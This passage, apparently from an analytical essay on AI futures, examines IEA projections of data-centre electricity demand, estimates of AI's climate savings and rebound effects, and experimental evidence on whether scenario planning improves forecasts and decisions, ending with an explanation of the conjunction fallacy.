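The 2030 figures for Lift-Off and Headwinds are approximate. They follow from the agency's statements that consumption triples by 2030 in Lift-Off and levels off after 2030 in Headwinds.

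These cases are closer to what-if forecasts than to stories about the future. Lift-Off and Headwinds each change adoption and bottlenecks together, so a reader can't tell how much either contributes. The set also has no case in which AI both spreads unusually fast and becomes unusually efficient. This omission is important because greater efficiency makes AI cheaper, which could make it spread faster.

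### What happened in 2025

The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. This was 17 per cent more than in 2024, while global electricity demand grew by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent.

If consumption grew at a steady rate from 2024 to 2030, each case would imply a different figure for 2025:

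Headwinds: 415 × 1.09 ≈ 452 TWh
Base: 415 × 1.147 ≈ 476 TWh
Lift-Off: 415 × 1.20 ≈ 498 TWh

The estimate of 485 TWh falls between the Base and Lift-Off scenarios, but these differ by only about 5 per cent after one year, and the agency acknowledges substantial uncertainty even about present consumption. The estimate is some evidence against Headwinds, although a slowdown could still come later.

The IEA barely changed its central projection for 2030, which is now 950 TWh. Capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and may rise by another 75 per cent in 2026, but memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections are all in short supply. These shortages may ease after 2030, and the agency says demand could then be even higher than it had projected.

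Most of this projected growth must come from newer uses such as AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, rather than from chatbots answering questions. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) points out that today's data centres use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

This means the Base Case includes a large social change without describing it. The agents must be working for someone, perhaps doing work that people used to do. Two of the British government's scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, could need the same amount of electricity, although far more people lose their jobs in the second. A minister who relied on the IEA cases alone might build enough power stations and still be unprepared for people who couldn't pay their electricity bills.

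### Who pays for the power lines?

The global totals also hide large differences between places. The IEA expects the United States and China to account for nearly 80 per cent of the growth in data-centre consumption to 2030. American data centres used about 540 kilowatt-hours per inhabitant in 2024, while African ones used less than one. By 2030 these figures are projected to rise to over 1,200 and slightly under two. The IEA also expects data centres to account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand over this period, but nearly half of the growth in the United States.

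Large AI data centres tend to be close to where people live. Kauf reports that 19 of 21 under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 inhabitants.

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' bills. Suppose a regional grid costs £100 million a year to run and delivers 1,000 gigawatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10p of the cost. A data centre then adds 250 gigawatt-hours of demand:

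- If the existing power lines have room, the cost falls to 8p.
- If the region has to spend another £50 million a year on new lines, it rises to 12p.
- If the data centre later closes and the region is still paying for those lines, it rises to 15p.

Once the region has built the lines, it depends on the data centre's business. The owner might have other sites to choose from, and could threaten to leave unless the region lowers its charges. The region could protect itself by making the owner pay for the lines in advance. The IEA similarly suggests that governments use electricity tariffs to divide such costs fairly. A model that reports only terawatt-hours would not show whether a region had protected itself.

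### How much could AI save?

AI can also reduce energy use, for instance by running factories more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3 per cent of the energy consumers use worldwide. Data centres in the Base Case would use about 4.3 exajoules of electricity that year. But the savings depend on removing obstacles to adoption. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle, and open data policies cover only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption.

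*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions from power, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. The baseline is a future based on governments' announced climate pledges.

Their estimate of how many people will adopt each low-carbon product has four steps:

1. They assume that a product's market share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up.
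2. They rate the product for affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, each on a scale of five colours from dark red to dark green. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible combinations.
3. They combine the three ratings into a score, giving them different weights in each sector, and match each score to a point on the curve.
4. They judge what the ratings will be in 2035 with and without AI, and compare the two market shares.

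For example, they expect alternatives to meat and dairy to have 8 to 14 per cent of the market in 2035 without extra help from AI. If AI finds proteins with a better taste and texture, the share rises to between 18 and 33 per cent. In a more ambitious version, AI also makes every product as cheap as the meat or dairy it replaces, and the share reaches 27 to 50 per cent.

The fourth step is a judgement about what AI will achieve, and the curve converts that judgement into a market share without testing it.

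| Sector | Main contribution of AI | Billion tonnes saved in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Matches supply and demand, so that wind and solar plants deliver up to 20% more | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Improves alternative proteins and encourages people to choose them | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Makes sharing easier and helps to find cheaper batteries | 0.5–0.6 |

Almost the whole range comes from uncertainty about food. The estimate for power is a single figure, and it may be optimistic. Software can reduce the wind power wasted when the grid can't take it, but it can't increase the wind itself, so a 20 per cent improvement looks more like an upper limit than a typical result.

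Stern and colleagues compare these savings with the extra emissions from all data centres, including those doing work unrelated to the climate. They estimate the increase at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year. This estimate is probably too high, since the IEA expects total data-centre emissions of only about 0.35 billion tonnes in 2035. Even if the increase were 1.6 billion tonnes, the savings in the power sector alone would be larger.

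The comparison still favours AI more than it should, because companies are already building the data centres, whereas the savings depend on grid operators, farmers and shoppers changing what they do. Stern and colleagues recognise this and argue that governments must steer AI towards uses that produce these savings, because markets may not. The comparison also leaves out the help AI gives to polluting activities, such as finding more oil.

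Outsiders can't fully check the estimate either. The article criticises earlier studies by Microsoft with PwC and by Google with BCG, partly for not disclosing all their methods. But the data behind its own figures are not openly available, and Systemiq, the consultancy where several of the researchers work, controls access to them.

### When efficiency increases use

Stern and colleagues also left out rebound, the part of an expected saving that disappears because efficiency lowers the cost of something and people use more of it. Suppose a hospital's software uses 10 watt-hours to read a scan, and the hospital orders 100,000 scans a year. That takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours. A new version of the software halves the energy per scan, so the hospital expects to save 500 kilowatt-hours. What it actually saves depends on how many scans it orders:

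100,000 scans × 5 Wh = 500 kWh
150,000 scans × 5 Wh = 750 kWh
250,000 scans × 5 Wh = 1,250 kWh

With 150,000 scans, the hospital loses half of the expected saving, a rebound of 50 per cent. With 250,000, it uses more electricity than before. Economists call this outcome Jevons' paradox. The classic example is coal, because people burned more of it as steam engines became more efficient. Rebound isn't necessarily waste, since the extra scans might detect cancers earlier.

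AI's own electricity use may be an example of rebound, in which greater efficiency leads to more use. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If it fell exactly tenfold in 2025, the 50 per cent rise in electricity use at AI data centres would mean they did the equivalent of 15 times as much work. Some of this increase was probably rebound, but AI also became more capable, which would have attracted users even without the efficiency gains. These totals don't show how much of the increase was rebound.

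The High Efficiency Case assumes that people use the same amount of AI as in the Base Case, so it includes no rebound. The efficiency gains save about 230 TWh in 2035. With a rebound of 50 per cent, they would save only 115 TWh, and consumption would be about 1,085 TWh instead of 970.

We can also work out how much rebound would cancel the climate benefit that Stern and colleagues found. The answer depends on which ends of their ranges we use:

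Smallest savings, largest increase: 1 − 1.6 / 3.2 = 50%
Largest savings, smallest increase: 1 − 0.4 / 5.4 ≈ 93%

Losing half of the total savings seems unlikely, though some sectors could come close. Cheap shared cars might attract people who would otherwise take the bus. Alternative proteins probably have a smaller rebound because people can only eat so much, although some might eat them in addition to meat.

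AI could also raise energy demand by making people richer, because they would spend some of the money on things that need energy, such as flights. The IEA modelled this with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and found that AI-driven growth could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. The increase is modest because much of the growth would be in services, which use relatively little energy. But it is similar to the 3 per cent that AI might save, so the two could roughly cancel out. The IEA concludes that energy policies and technologies matter much more than this growth effect.

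### Adding AI to climate scenarios

In a 2024 *Nature* commentary, *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?*, Luers, Koomey and colleagues, several of them from Microsoft, called for scenarios that explore AI's wider effects on the climate. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's summary of the same title, they put AI's direct emissions at about 0.01 per cent of the global total. They expected this share to stay relatively small but thought the indirect effects could be huge. Koomey (2024), in *Our Nature commentary on AI scenarios, out today*, stresses the need for a standard set of scenarios. If each research group invented its own AI future, nobody could tell whether their results differed because of the climate model or because of the AI scenario.

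Climate researchers already share a standard set of five social storylines, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). These describe a turn towards sustainability, a continuation of past trends, rivalry between regions, deep inequality, and rapid growth based on fossil fuels. Each comes with projections of population, education, urban growth and income, from which modellers estimate energy use and emissions. Researchers developed the SSPs in the 2010s, before chatbots and AI agents were in wide use.

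AI would probably have different effects in each pathway. In the sustainability pathway, governments might use it to balance grids that run on wind and sun. In the fossil-fuel pathway, the same software might help companies extract oil more cheaply. In the inequality pathway, rich countries might get most of the new income while poor ones couldn't afford the tools that save energy. A sixth pathway called "AI" would miss these differences. Modellers could instead combine each of the five pathways with slow, medium and fast AI progress, but that would produce 15 futures, and they would need to drop some, as the British government did with its 32.

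Two later pieces of work provide part of what such scenarios need. The IEA's growth model estimates how extra income from AI changes energy demand, and Stern and colleagues' curves estimate how AI affects the spread of low-carbon products. Both start from IEA projections, so climate modellers would have to recalculate the effects using each pathway's population and income. They would also have to add rebound, the increase in use when energy services become cheaper. Rebound could differ between pathways, for example because a carbon tax would reduce it.

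### Seeds that already exist

The Seeds of Good Anthropocenes project starts from small existing initiatives rather than global totals. "Anthropocene" is a name for the present age, in which human activity affects the whole planet. The project's researchers call the initiatives "seeds" and ask what the future might look like if several grew and influenced one another.

Suppose a workshop chooses three seeds: a swimming pool heated by a small data centre, a farmers' cooperative that shares its soil data, and volunteers who count the fish in a river. In the future the participants imagine, the cooperative owns the data centre, its software helps farmers use less fertiliser, and the volunteers check whether the river recovers. People rely on AI, but they own it and can find out whether it works.

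Starting from seeds, or small initiatives that already exist, avoids one weakness of the Hungarian panel's backcasting, which described a less profit-driven world without identifying what would start the change. With a seed, somebody has already taken the first step and can explain what it took and who objected. But an initiative's existence on a small scale is weak evidence that it can grow. The Dutch projects on food and land led to new activity, but it was still confined to niches years later.

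Growth can also run into physical limits. If a pool needs 100 kilowatts of heat, a 100-megawatt data centre produces enough for about 1,000 pools, far more than any town has. Heating a pool this way works for a small data centre, but would use only a tiny part of the heat from the large ones that account for most of the growth in AI. Readers of a story about the pool would not see this limit unless someone did the calculation.

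### A place for the river

Some designers want non-human interests to count from the start. *Net Zero needs AI*, an article on Microsoft's website, claims that the world can't reach net-zero emissions by 2050 without AI. *More-than-Human Net Zero Futures*, a paper from Lancaster University, criticises visions of net zero that focus on technology in this way. It argues that they offer a single, narrow future and rely on the habits of design that helped to cause the problem. It proposes treating plants, animals and landscapes as stakeholders, along with people and technologies, and describes three workshop tools:

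- InterNET ZERO, a game in which players explore the effects of AI systems that make decisions about people's energy supply.
- "Giga-mapping", in which participants draw everyone and everything involved in an AI system, then mark who depends on whom, who trusts whom and who has the most power.
- "Pace layering", in which they sort the parts of a system into six layers that change at different speeds, and discuss what is holding back change in each.

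The paper reports no workshop results, so it can't show whether people who use these tools make different decisions. Its few figures also need careful reading. In a passage about making one image, it gives 11.49 kilowatt-hours for the least efficient image-generating software, which is more electricity than a typical British home uses in a day. That figure almost certainly refers to about a thousand images, since the paper gives 0.012 kilowatt-hours for an image from a common tool.

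Representing a river in a workshop is harder, because a person has to speak for it and may favour the anglers over the fish. Students in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Exploring Human-AI Ensembles* (2025) designed a game about a conflict between housing and nature protection in 2030, with a chatbot to present the views of missing stakeholders. They warned that the chatbot could distort the voices of marginalised people. A workshop can ask people whether the chatbot represented them correctly, but it can't ask fish, so it would be safer for the person representing them to have measurements of what fish need to survive.

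The river also shows a limit of thinking about dependence only as bargaining. A town and a data centre may both need its water, but the river has no goals and can't demand anything in return. If they take too much, it runs low. Contracts between people and AI would not prevent this, because both sides could gain from a deal that drained the river. The Hungarian panel answered with a rule that people and AI together must stay within what the planet can bear, but no one can apply such a rule without numerical limits.

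Suppose the river carries 2,000 litres a second in a dry August. The fish need 1,500, the town takes 400 and the data centre needs 150, which leaves the river 50 litres a second short. A giga-map would show that the three compete, and the measurements show that the data centre could end the shortage by using a third less water for a few weeks. It might move some of its work to another region. The IEA proposes something similar for electricity: data centres would get faster grid connections if they agreed to cut their demand when power is short. The town would still have to decide which work to move first, and the hospital would want its scans moved last.

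## Do scenario exercises improve people's judgement?

Suppose the town's councillors spend a day on scenarios before they sign a water contract with the data centre. The day could help them in four ways:

- They might think more widely, for instance by considering a drought that comes just as demand for AI surges.
- They might become less overconfident, meaning less sure of themselves than they were when their knowledge didn't justify it. A councillor who expected the river to carry between 1,900 and 2,100 litres a second might widen this range.
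- They might forecast more accurately and name a figure closer to what the river later carries.
- They might make a better decision, such as insisting on a right to cut off the data centre in a dry August.

A person can gain one of these four benefits without the others. A councillor who gives a wide range may still centre it in the wrong place, and a cautious contract can protect the town from a drought that nobody predicted. Claims that scenarios "improve judgement" often do not distinguish between the four, although the evidence for each is quite different.

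### Experts on roads and ports

The most realistic tests took place at American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next 30 years. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran three workshops for experts, including owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. In the morning, groups of 10 to 15 each worked on a single scenario and divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that scenario. The experts then answered the original questions again before lunch. In the afternoon, everyone compared the results from all the scenarios and answered the questions a final time.

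At a workshop for an ocean port, 71 per cent of the experts' judgements about investments had changed by lunchtime. Of the changed judgements, 63 per cent became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and 69 per cent became less favourable when the group had found it wasteful.

This suggests that the experts applied the scenarios. But there was no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. People who answer a seven-point question twice may pick a different point the second time without having learned anything. The direction of the changes is more informative, but the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so some of the agreement comes from how usefulness was defined.

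Experts who had been completely certain changed only 37 per cent of their judgements. The exercise may therefore have least effect on the people who most need it. Part of this result is an artefact, however, because someone already certain that a port should be built can't become more favourable.

The workshops also don't show how many new possibilities the experts thought of, so they are only indirect evidence of wider thinking.

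### Wider ranges and higher confidence

In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported two tests of whether scenarios change the ranges people give for uncertain quantities. MBA students chose a strategic issue, forecast figures such as a profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. Their ranges widened after they used scenarios. There was no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges simply because someone asked them to think again.

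In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then make forecasts for the next fifty years on topics including Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one.

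These results may not conflict, although Phadnis and colleagues treat them as contradictory. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguish confidence (how sure people are that a forecast is right) from subjective uncertainty (how wide a range of values they think possible). Schoemaker measured the range. A student could widen her range for annual murders in Chicago from 400–600 to 300–900 and still feel surer of her forecast, because she now has a story to support it.

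The transport experts' confidence barely changed on average. At the port, average confidence was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent after it. At a state transport department, experts were "highly certain" of 158 judgements beforehand and 157 afterwards.

According to *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who saw a second, opposing scenario made more extreme forecasts for the original one and were more confident in them. Readers of the British government's scenarios might similarly expect less of AI in Slow Burn after reading Take-Off.

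None of these results shows whether people's confidence became more justified. To find out, researchers have to compare that confidence with what happens. Suppose the students meant their ranges to contain the true figure nine times in ten. Widening the ranges would be an improvement if they had contained it only five times in ten, but would make them less useful if they had already contained it nine times in ten.

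### A total of 158 per cent

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is best known for measuring the accuracy of political experts' predictions. The most accurate experts were "foxes", who draw on many ideas, rather than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. Tetlock also ran scenario exercises, which had the opposite result. The economist Bryan Caplan describes them on Econlib (2006).

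Tetlock asked experts to imagine ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to roughly 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Foxes who specialised in the topic made the biggest errors, while hedgehogs made smaller ones because they refused to take odd possibilities seriously.

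The imagined hospital can show how such an error arises. Suppose a planner thinks that in 2035 the hospital will either use its present software supplier, use a rival, or have gone back to radiologists. She then spends an afternoon inventing stories. A rival halves its price, or a court cancels the old contract. Hackers disable the software for a winter, or it misses hundreds of tumours. Each story makes its outcome easier to picture, so she raises the probability and forgets to lower the others:

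| Who reads the scans in 2035? | Before | After | After, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present supplier | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| A rival | 30% | 50% | 33% |
| Radiologists | 10% | 40% | 27% |
| Total | 100% | 150% | 100% |

If someone sold her three tickets, one for each outcome, and the winning ticket paid £1, she would be willing to pay 60p, 50p and 40p for them. She would spend £1.50 and get £1 back, whatever happened.

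Dividing each figure by the total removes the contradiction, but the afternoon has still changed her forecast. We can measure the effect with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. If the hospital keeps its present supplier, the forecast she made before the exercise scores:

(0.6 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26

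Her rescaled forecast scores 0.54, about twice as bad. If the radiologists return instead, the exercise improves her score from 1.26 to 0.81. So imagining unlikely outcomes improves a forecast's score if an unlikely outcome happens and worsens it otherwise.

Tetlock's scenario exercises mostly didn't improve experts' judgement. But the same experts might have looked perceptive if Canada had broken up, and two topics are too few to show how often this kind of imagination helps. The exercises are better evidence for the arithmetical error, which is an error whatever happens. They also don't show that open-mindedness is generally bad for forecasting. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, reports in its review of Tetlock's book that the best experts were open-minded, though this put them at risk of confusion.

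### A 45-minute lesson in scenarios

Tetlock later helped to run a much larger test of whether people could learn to avoid such mistakes, as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly gave forecasters one of two lessons, each about 45 minutes long, or no lesson (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014).

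The scenario lesson taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving competing outcomes probabilities that sum to more than 100 per cent. The probability lesson taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

The forecasters then answered questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In the first year, 85 questions were settled and scored. These are the average Brier scores for forecasts made in the first week that a question was open, so lower is better:

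| Lesson | Working alone | Working in teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, people who took the scenario lesson made more accurate forecasts than people who took neither lesson, and people who took the probability lesson did better still. The differences were modest but larger than chance would easily explain.

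This is good evidence that a lesson about scenarios can improve forecasts, since the study had random assignment, a control group and real events. It is less clear that imagining scenarios caused the improvement. The lesson also taught people to make their probabilities add up, and that alone might account for some of the gain. No group took both lessons, so we don't know whether they would work better together. The questions were also open for an average of 102 days, which is a long way from forecasting the role of AI in 2045. (The role-players in Kesten Green's experiments also forecast well, but they were acting out a conflict rather than comparing scenarios.)

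### When the stories were noise

Scenarios made forecasts worse in an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019, *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*). The 68 business students who took part saw 20 weeks of sales figures for six phones and tablets, then forecast the next week's sales and decided how many of each product to make. Some saw only the sales figures. Others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language.

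The researchers had invented the sales figures by adding random variation to an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. The students' average errors were:

| What students saw | Average error in units |
|---|---|
| Sales figures only | 16.9 |
| Figures and mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Figures and strong scenarios | 23.4 |

Commercial forecasting software was off by 10.7 units. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. Nearly all the students in every group greatly underestimated how much sales varied.

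People who forecast from a graph tend to put too much weight on the latest figure, and the scenarios seem to have made this worse. If sales had just risen, students apparently believed the optimistic story and ignored the pessimistic one. Their forecasts should not have risen with the latest figure at all, but for every 10 units that figure was above the average, they rose by about 11 without scenarios and 15 with them.

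The students who had read scenarios also made worse production plans. Their plans would have sold 628 to 643 units on average, compared with 665 for the other students. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the software's, the groups no longer differed significantly, so the difference in plans probably came from the students' forecasts.

The experiment is a harsh test because the scenarios contained no useful information. One described a dispute with a supplier, which in a real company might well reduce sales. The result shows that people can use a story to justify overreacting to noise, but it doesn't mean that companies should ignore news about their suppliers. The experiment also concerned the following week, when past figures are usually a good guide, whereas planners turn to scenarios when they expect the past no longer to be a good guide.

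An older experiment had a similar result, though. Goodwin and colleagues report that Schnaars and Topol (1987) gave forecasters optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios along with past sales figures. The forecasters became more confident but no more accurate.

### Is a flexible decision a better one?

Scenario exercises have had their most favourable results in studies of decisions. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) report an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, managers may prefer software that "finds 95 per cent of tumours" to software that "misses 5 per cent". Scenario planning also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions.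 Someone who has spent longer on a decision may rate it more highly even if it is no better.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. The tool presented the uncertain future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those who saw scenarios more often chose robust strategies, which performed well across the full range of possible conditions. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

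Phadnis and colleagues found a similar change at their third workshop, where 27 experts chose strategies for 13 kinds of transport infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside and choose the projects later. During the workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the share for the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 per cent. However, the questionnaire told the experts how flexible each strategy was, so some may have guessed which answer the organisers wanted.

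A flexible or robust choice is not always a better one. Suppose a region can sign a ten-year contract for its scan-reading software at £5 million a year, or renew every year at £6 million. Renewing costs £10 million more over the decade. If the supplier fails, though, the long contract will cost the region an extra £30 million. Flexibility is then worth buying, on average, only if the chance of failure is more than a third:

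£10 million / £30 million ≈ 33%

If the real chance is 20 per cent, the region would be paying £10 million to avoid an expected loss of £6 million on the long contract. But officials who have spent a day imagining the supplier's collapse might put the chance at 40 per cent and decide the flexible contract is worth the £10 million. Attention to bad futures, which led to robust choices in the fishery experiment, can therefore also lead people to overpay for protection against them.

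The region might still choose to pay, because a hospital that can't read its scans is a disaster, and only part of the harm is financial. The chance of failure is also hard to estimate. Robust choices make most sense when probabilities are this uncertain and a bad outcome would be hard to reverse. The fishery and transport studies are therefore fairly good evidence that scenarios make people more cautious, but whether people need more caution depends on the decision.

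### Why there is so little evidence

Researchers usually judge a decision-making method by its results, but the results of a 30-year plan take 30 years to arrive. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) builds on research that began in 1988. Tetlock and colleagues extended that research in 1997 and analysed the forecasts in 2022 and 2023. They studied expertise rather than scenarios, but a proper test of scenarios about AI in 2045 would also take decades, and few researchers have a grant or a career that long.

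Comparing companies is quicker but has other problems. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, which found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. However, the firms had chosen to use it, and a profitable firm can more easily afford a planning department. Companies also tend to keep their strategies private, and consultants run the exercises so differently that results from one exercise may not apply to another.

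Much of the remaining evidence consists of success stories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, a scenario called "Brave New World", about a deregulated global market, convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. Nobody knows what they would have done without it, and the article itself calls such examples anecdotal. Companies and consultants also have less reason to publicise cases where a vivid scenario led to a bad investment. Shell's purchase of half a nuclear reactor business is a rare example that became public.

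*Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning*, by the consultancy McKinsey, acknowledges that overconfidence and neglect of unlikely events, which scenarios are meant to correct, can also spoil the scenario exercise. If managers think a crash is impossible, they may leave it out of all their scenarios.

Recent academic work is cautious too. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025), by twenty researchers from the University of Southampton, surveys the ways different disciplines think about the future, from computer models to novels. The researchers regard stories as essential to planning but "no guarantee of success", and think that little happens unless people engage with the stories. Their evidence comes from published work and two workshops at their university, and it doesn't compare people who used scenarios with people who didn't.

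### If the aim is to learn

Many practitioners would say that these experiments measure the wrong thing. Arie de Geus, who worked on planning at Shell, described the purpose of scenarios there as "changing minds, not making plans". Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, list learning and changes in managers' mental models (their understanding of how a market or an organisation works) among the benefits that people attribute to scenarios. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, a review of the field, adds better sense-making and fewer biases.

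The reply is partly right. A manager might learn from a scenario how a supplier gains power over its customers, and use that knowledge in a future that no scenario described. But the claim that scenarios help people learn needs evidence as much as a claim that they are accurate, because an exercise may change people's minds for the worse, as Tetlock's experts showed.

Asking participants whether they learned something is not enough to show that a scenario exercise improved their judgement. In the phone experiment, students who had read scenarios rated them about 4.2 out of 5 for improving their thinking about the future and about 4.3 for helping with their forecasts, but their forecasting errors were around 40 per cent larger than those of students who had read none.

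A better test would measure what people understand and can do some time after the exercise. Suppose the British health department randomly assigned 200 officials to spend a day either working through the government's five AI scenarios or discussing a factual briefing on the same subjects. Without the briefing group, the department couldn't tell the effect of the scenarios from the effect of a day away from normal work.

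Six months later, all the officials would explain in writing how a hospital could become dependent on a single supplier and what the warning signs would be. Assessors who didn't know which group each official had been in would count the correct causes and the mistakes. The officials would then deal with a simulated crisis that neither the scenarios nor the briefing had covered, such as a supplier that stops updating its software after a takeover. If the scenario group did better, it would have learned something that applies beyond the five scenarios. The department could also check whether either group had changed any real contracts.

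Such a trial would also properly test AI scenarios. The public workshops on the British government's first set had no comparison group, since all 32 participants saw the scenarios. A third group of officials could read only *AI 2027*, to test whether one vivid story makes people surer of the future than five contrasting ones. In Kuhn and Sniezek's study, one scenario raised students' confidence about as much as two.

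## Why do detailed stories seem likely, and should scenarios carry probabilities?

A good story can make an outcome seem more likely, although every detail in it is one more thing that has to come true. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the hospital's software supplier will fail by 2030. She can't give a 15 per cent chance to "hackers attack the supplier and it fails by 2030", because the 10 per cent already includes that case. People who rate a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

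### An invasion of Poland

In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more.

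The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 students answered one about a flood:

| Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (the Soviet Union invades Poland) |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (oil prices rise dramatically) |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (an earthquake in California causes it) |

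The figures are geometric means, averages that a few very high answers can't dominate. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate but more than tripled it.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Those who saw the break alone may have estimated too low because they failed to think of a cause, which the story supplied. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination in this way, but thought it could be "highly misleading" to use them as the main tool for judging probability. Someone who reads a single scenario is like the forecasters who saw only the detailed version, with nothing to compare it against.

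The causal link between details seems to account for much of the error. In another problem, 58 per cent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29 per cent made the error. Because scenario writers are supposed to supply causes, the better they do their job, the more their readers are likely to overestimate the story's probability.

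The psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) challenged this line of research, arguing that such "biases are not biases". Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that people make large errors about frequencies as well as about the probability of single events. Planners can leave that dispute open, because a bet on the supplier failing would still pay out every time a bet on both hackers and failure did. People mostly accept this kind of reasoning once they see it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 Stanford students a similar argument about dice, alongside a tempting wrong one, 76 per cent chose the right one. A planner could therefore ask colleagues for the probability of an outcome first, and only then for the probability of the story that leads to it.

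### Five steps to mutual dependence

Long stories are unlikely even when each step is likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole chain is about 35 per cent:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Here is an invented story in which people and AI companies reach a stable mutual dependence. The percentages are also invented:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance that the story is still on course |
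|---|---|---|
| By 2032, AI does most routine office work | 80% | 80% |
| Governments pay for crews who can run essential services without AI | 60% | 48% |
| At least three rival companies supply the most capable AI | 50% | 24% |
| In 2040, those companies still need people to run power stations and chip factories | 70% | 17% |
| Neither side finds a way to do without the other before 2045 | 70% | 12% |

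Each step has at least a 50 per cent chance of happening, but the whole story has only a 12 per cent chance. Small errors in the estimates also compound. If every estimate in the middle column is ten percentage points too high, the real chance is 5 per cent.

The story can fail in five places, and no single failure is especially likely. The most probable, that governments don't pay for the crews, has a 32 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.4), but together the five add up to 88 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios favour the success of a plan because success follows one path that is easy to picture, while failure can come in many ways that each seem improbable.

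But the 12 per cent applies only to this route. People and AI companies might come to depend on each other without any crews, perhaps because a shortage of robots keeps human technicians in demand until 2060. If routes without crews have a combined chance of 15 per cent, the chance of mutual dependence is 27 per cent. Someone who rejects mutual dependence because one story about it is improbable is also making a mistake.

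### What counts as the same future?

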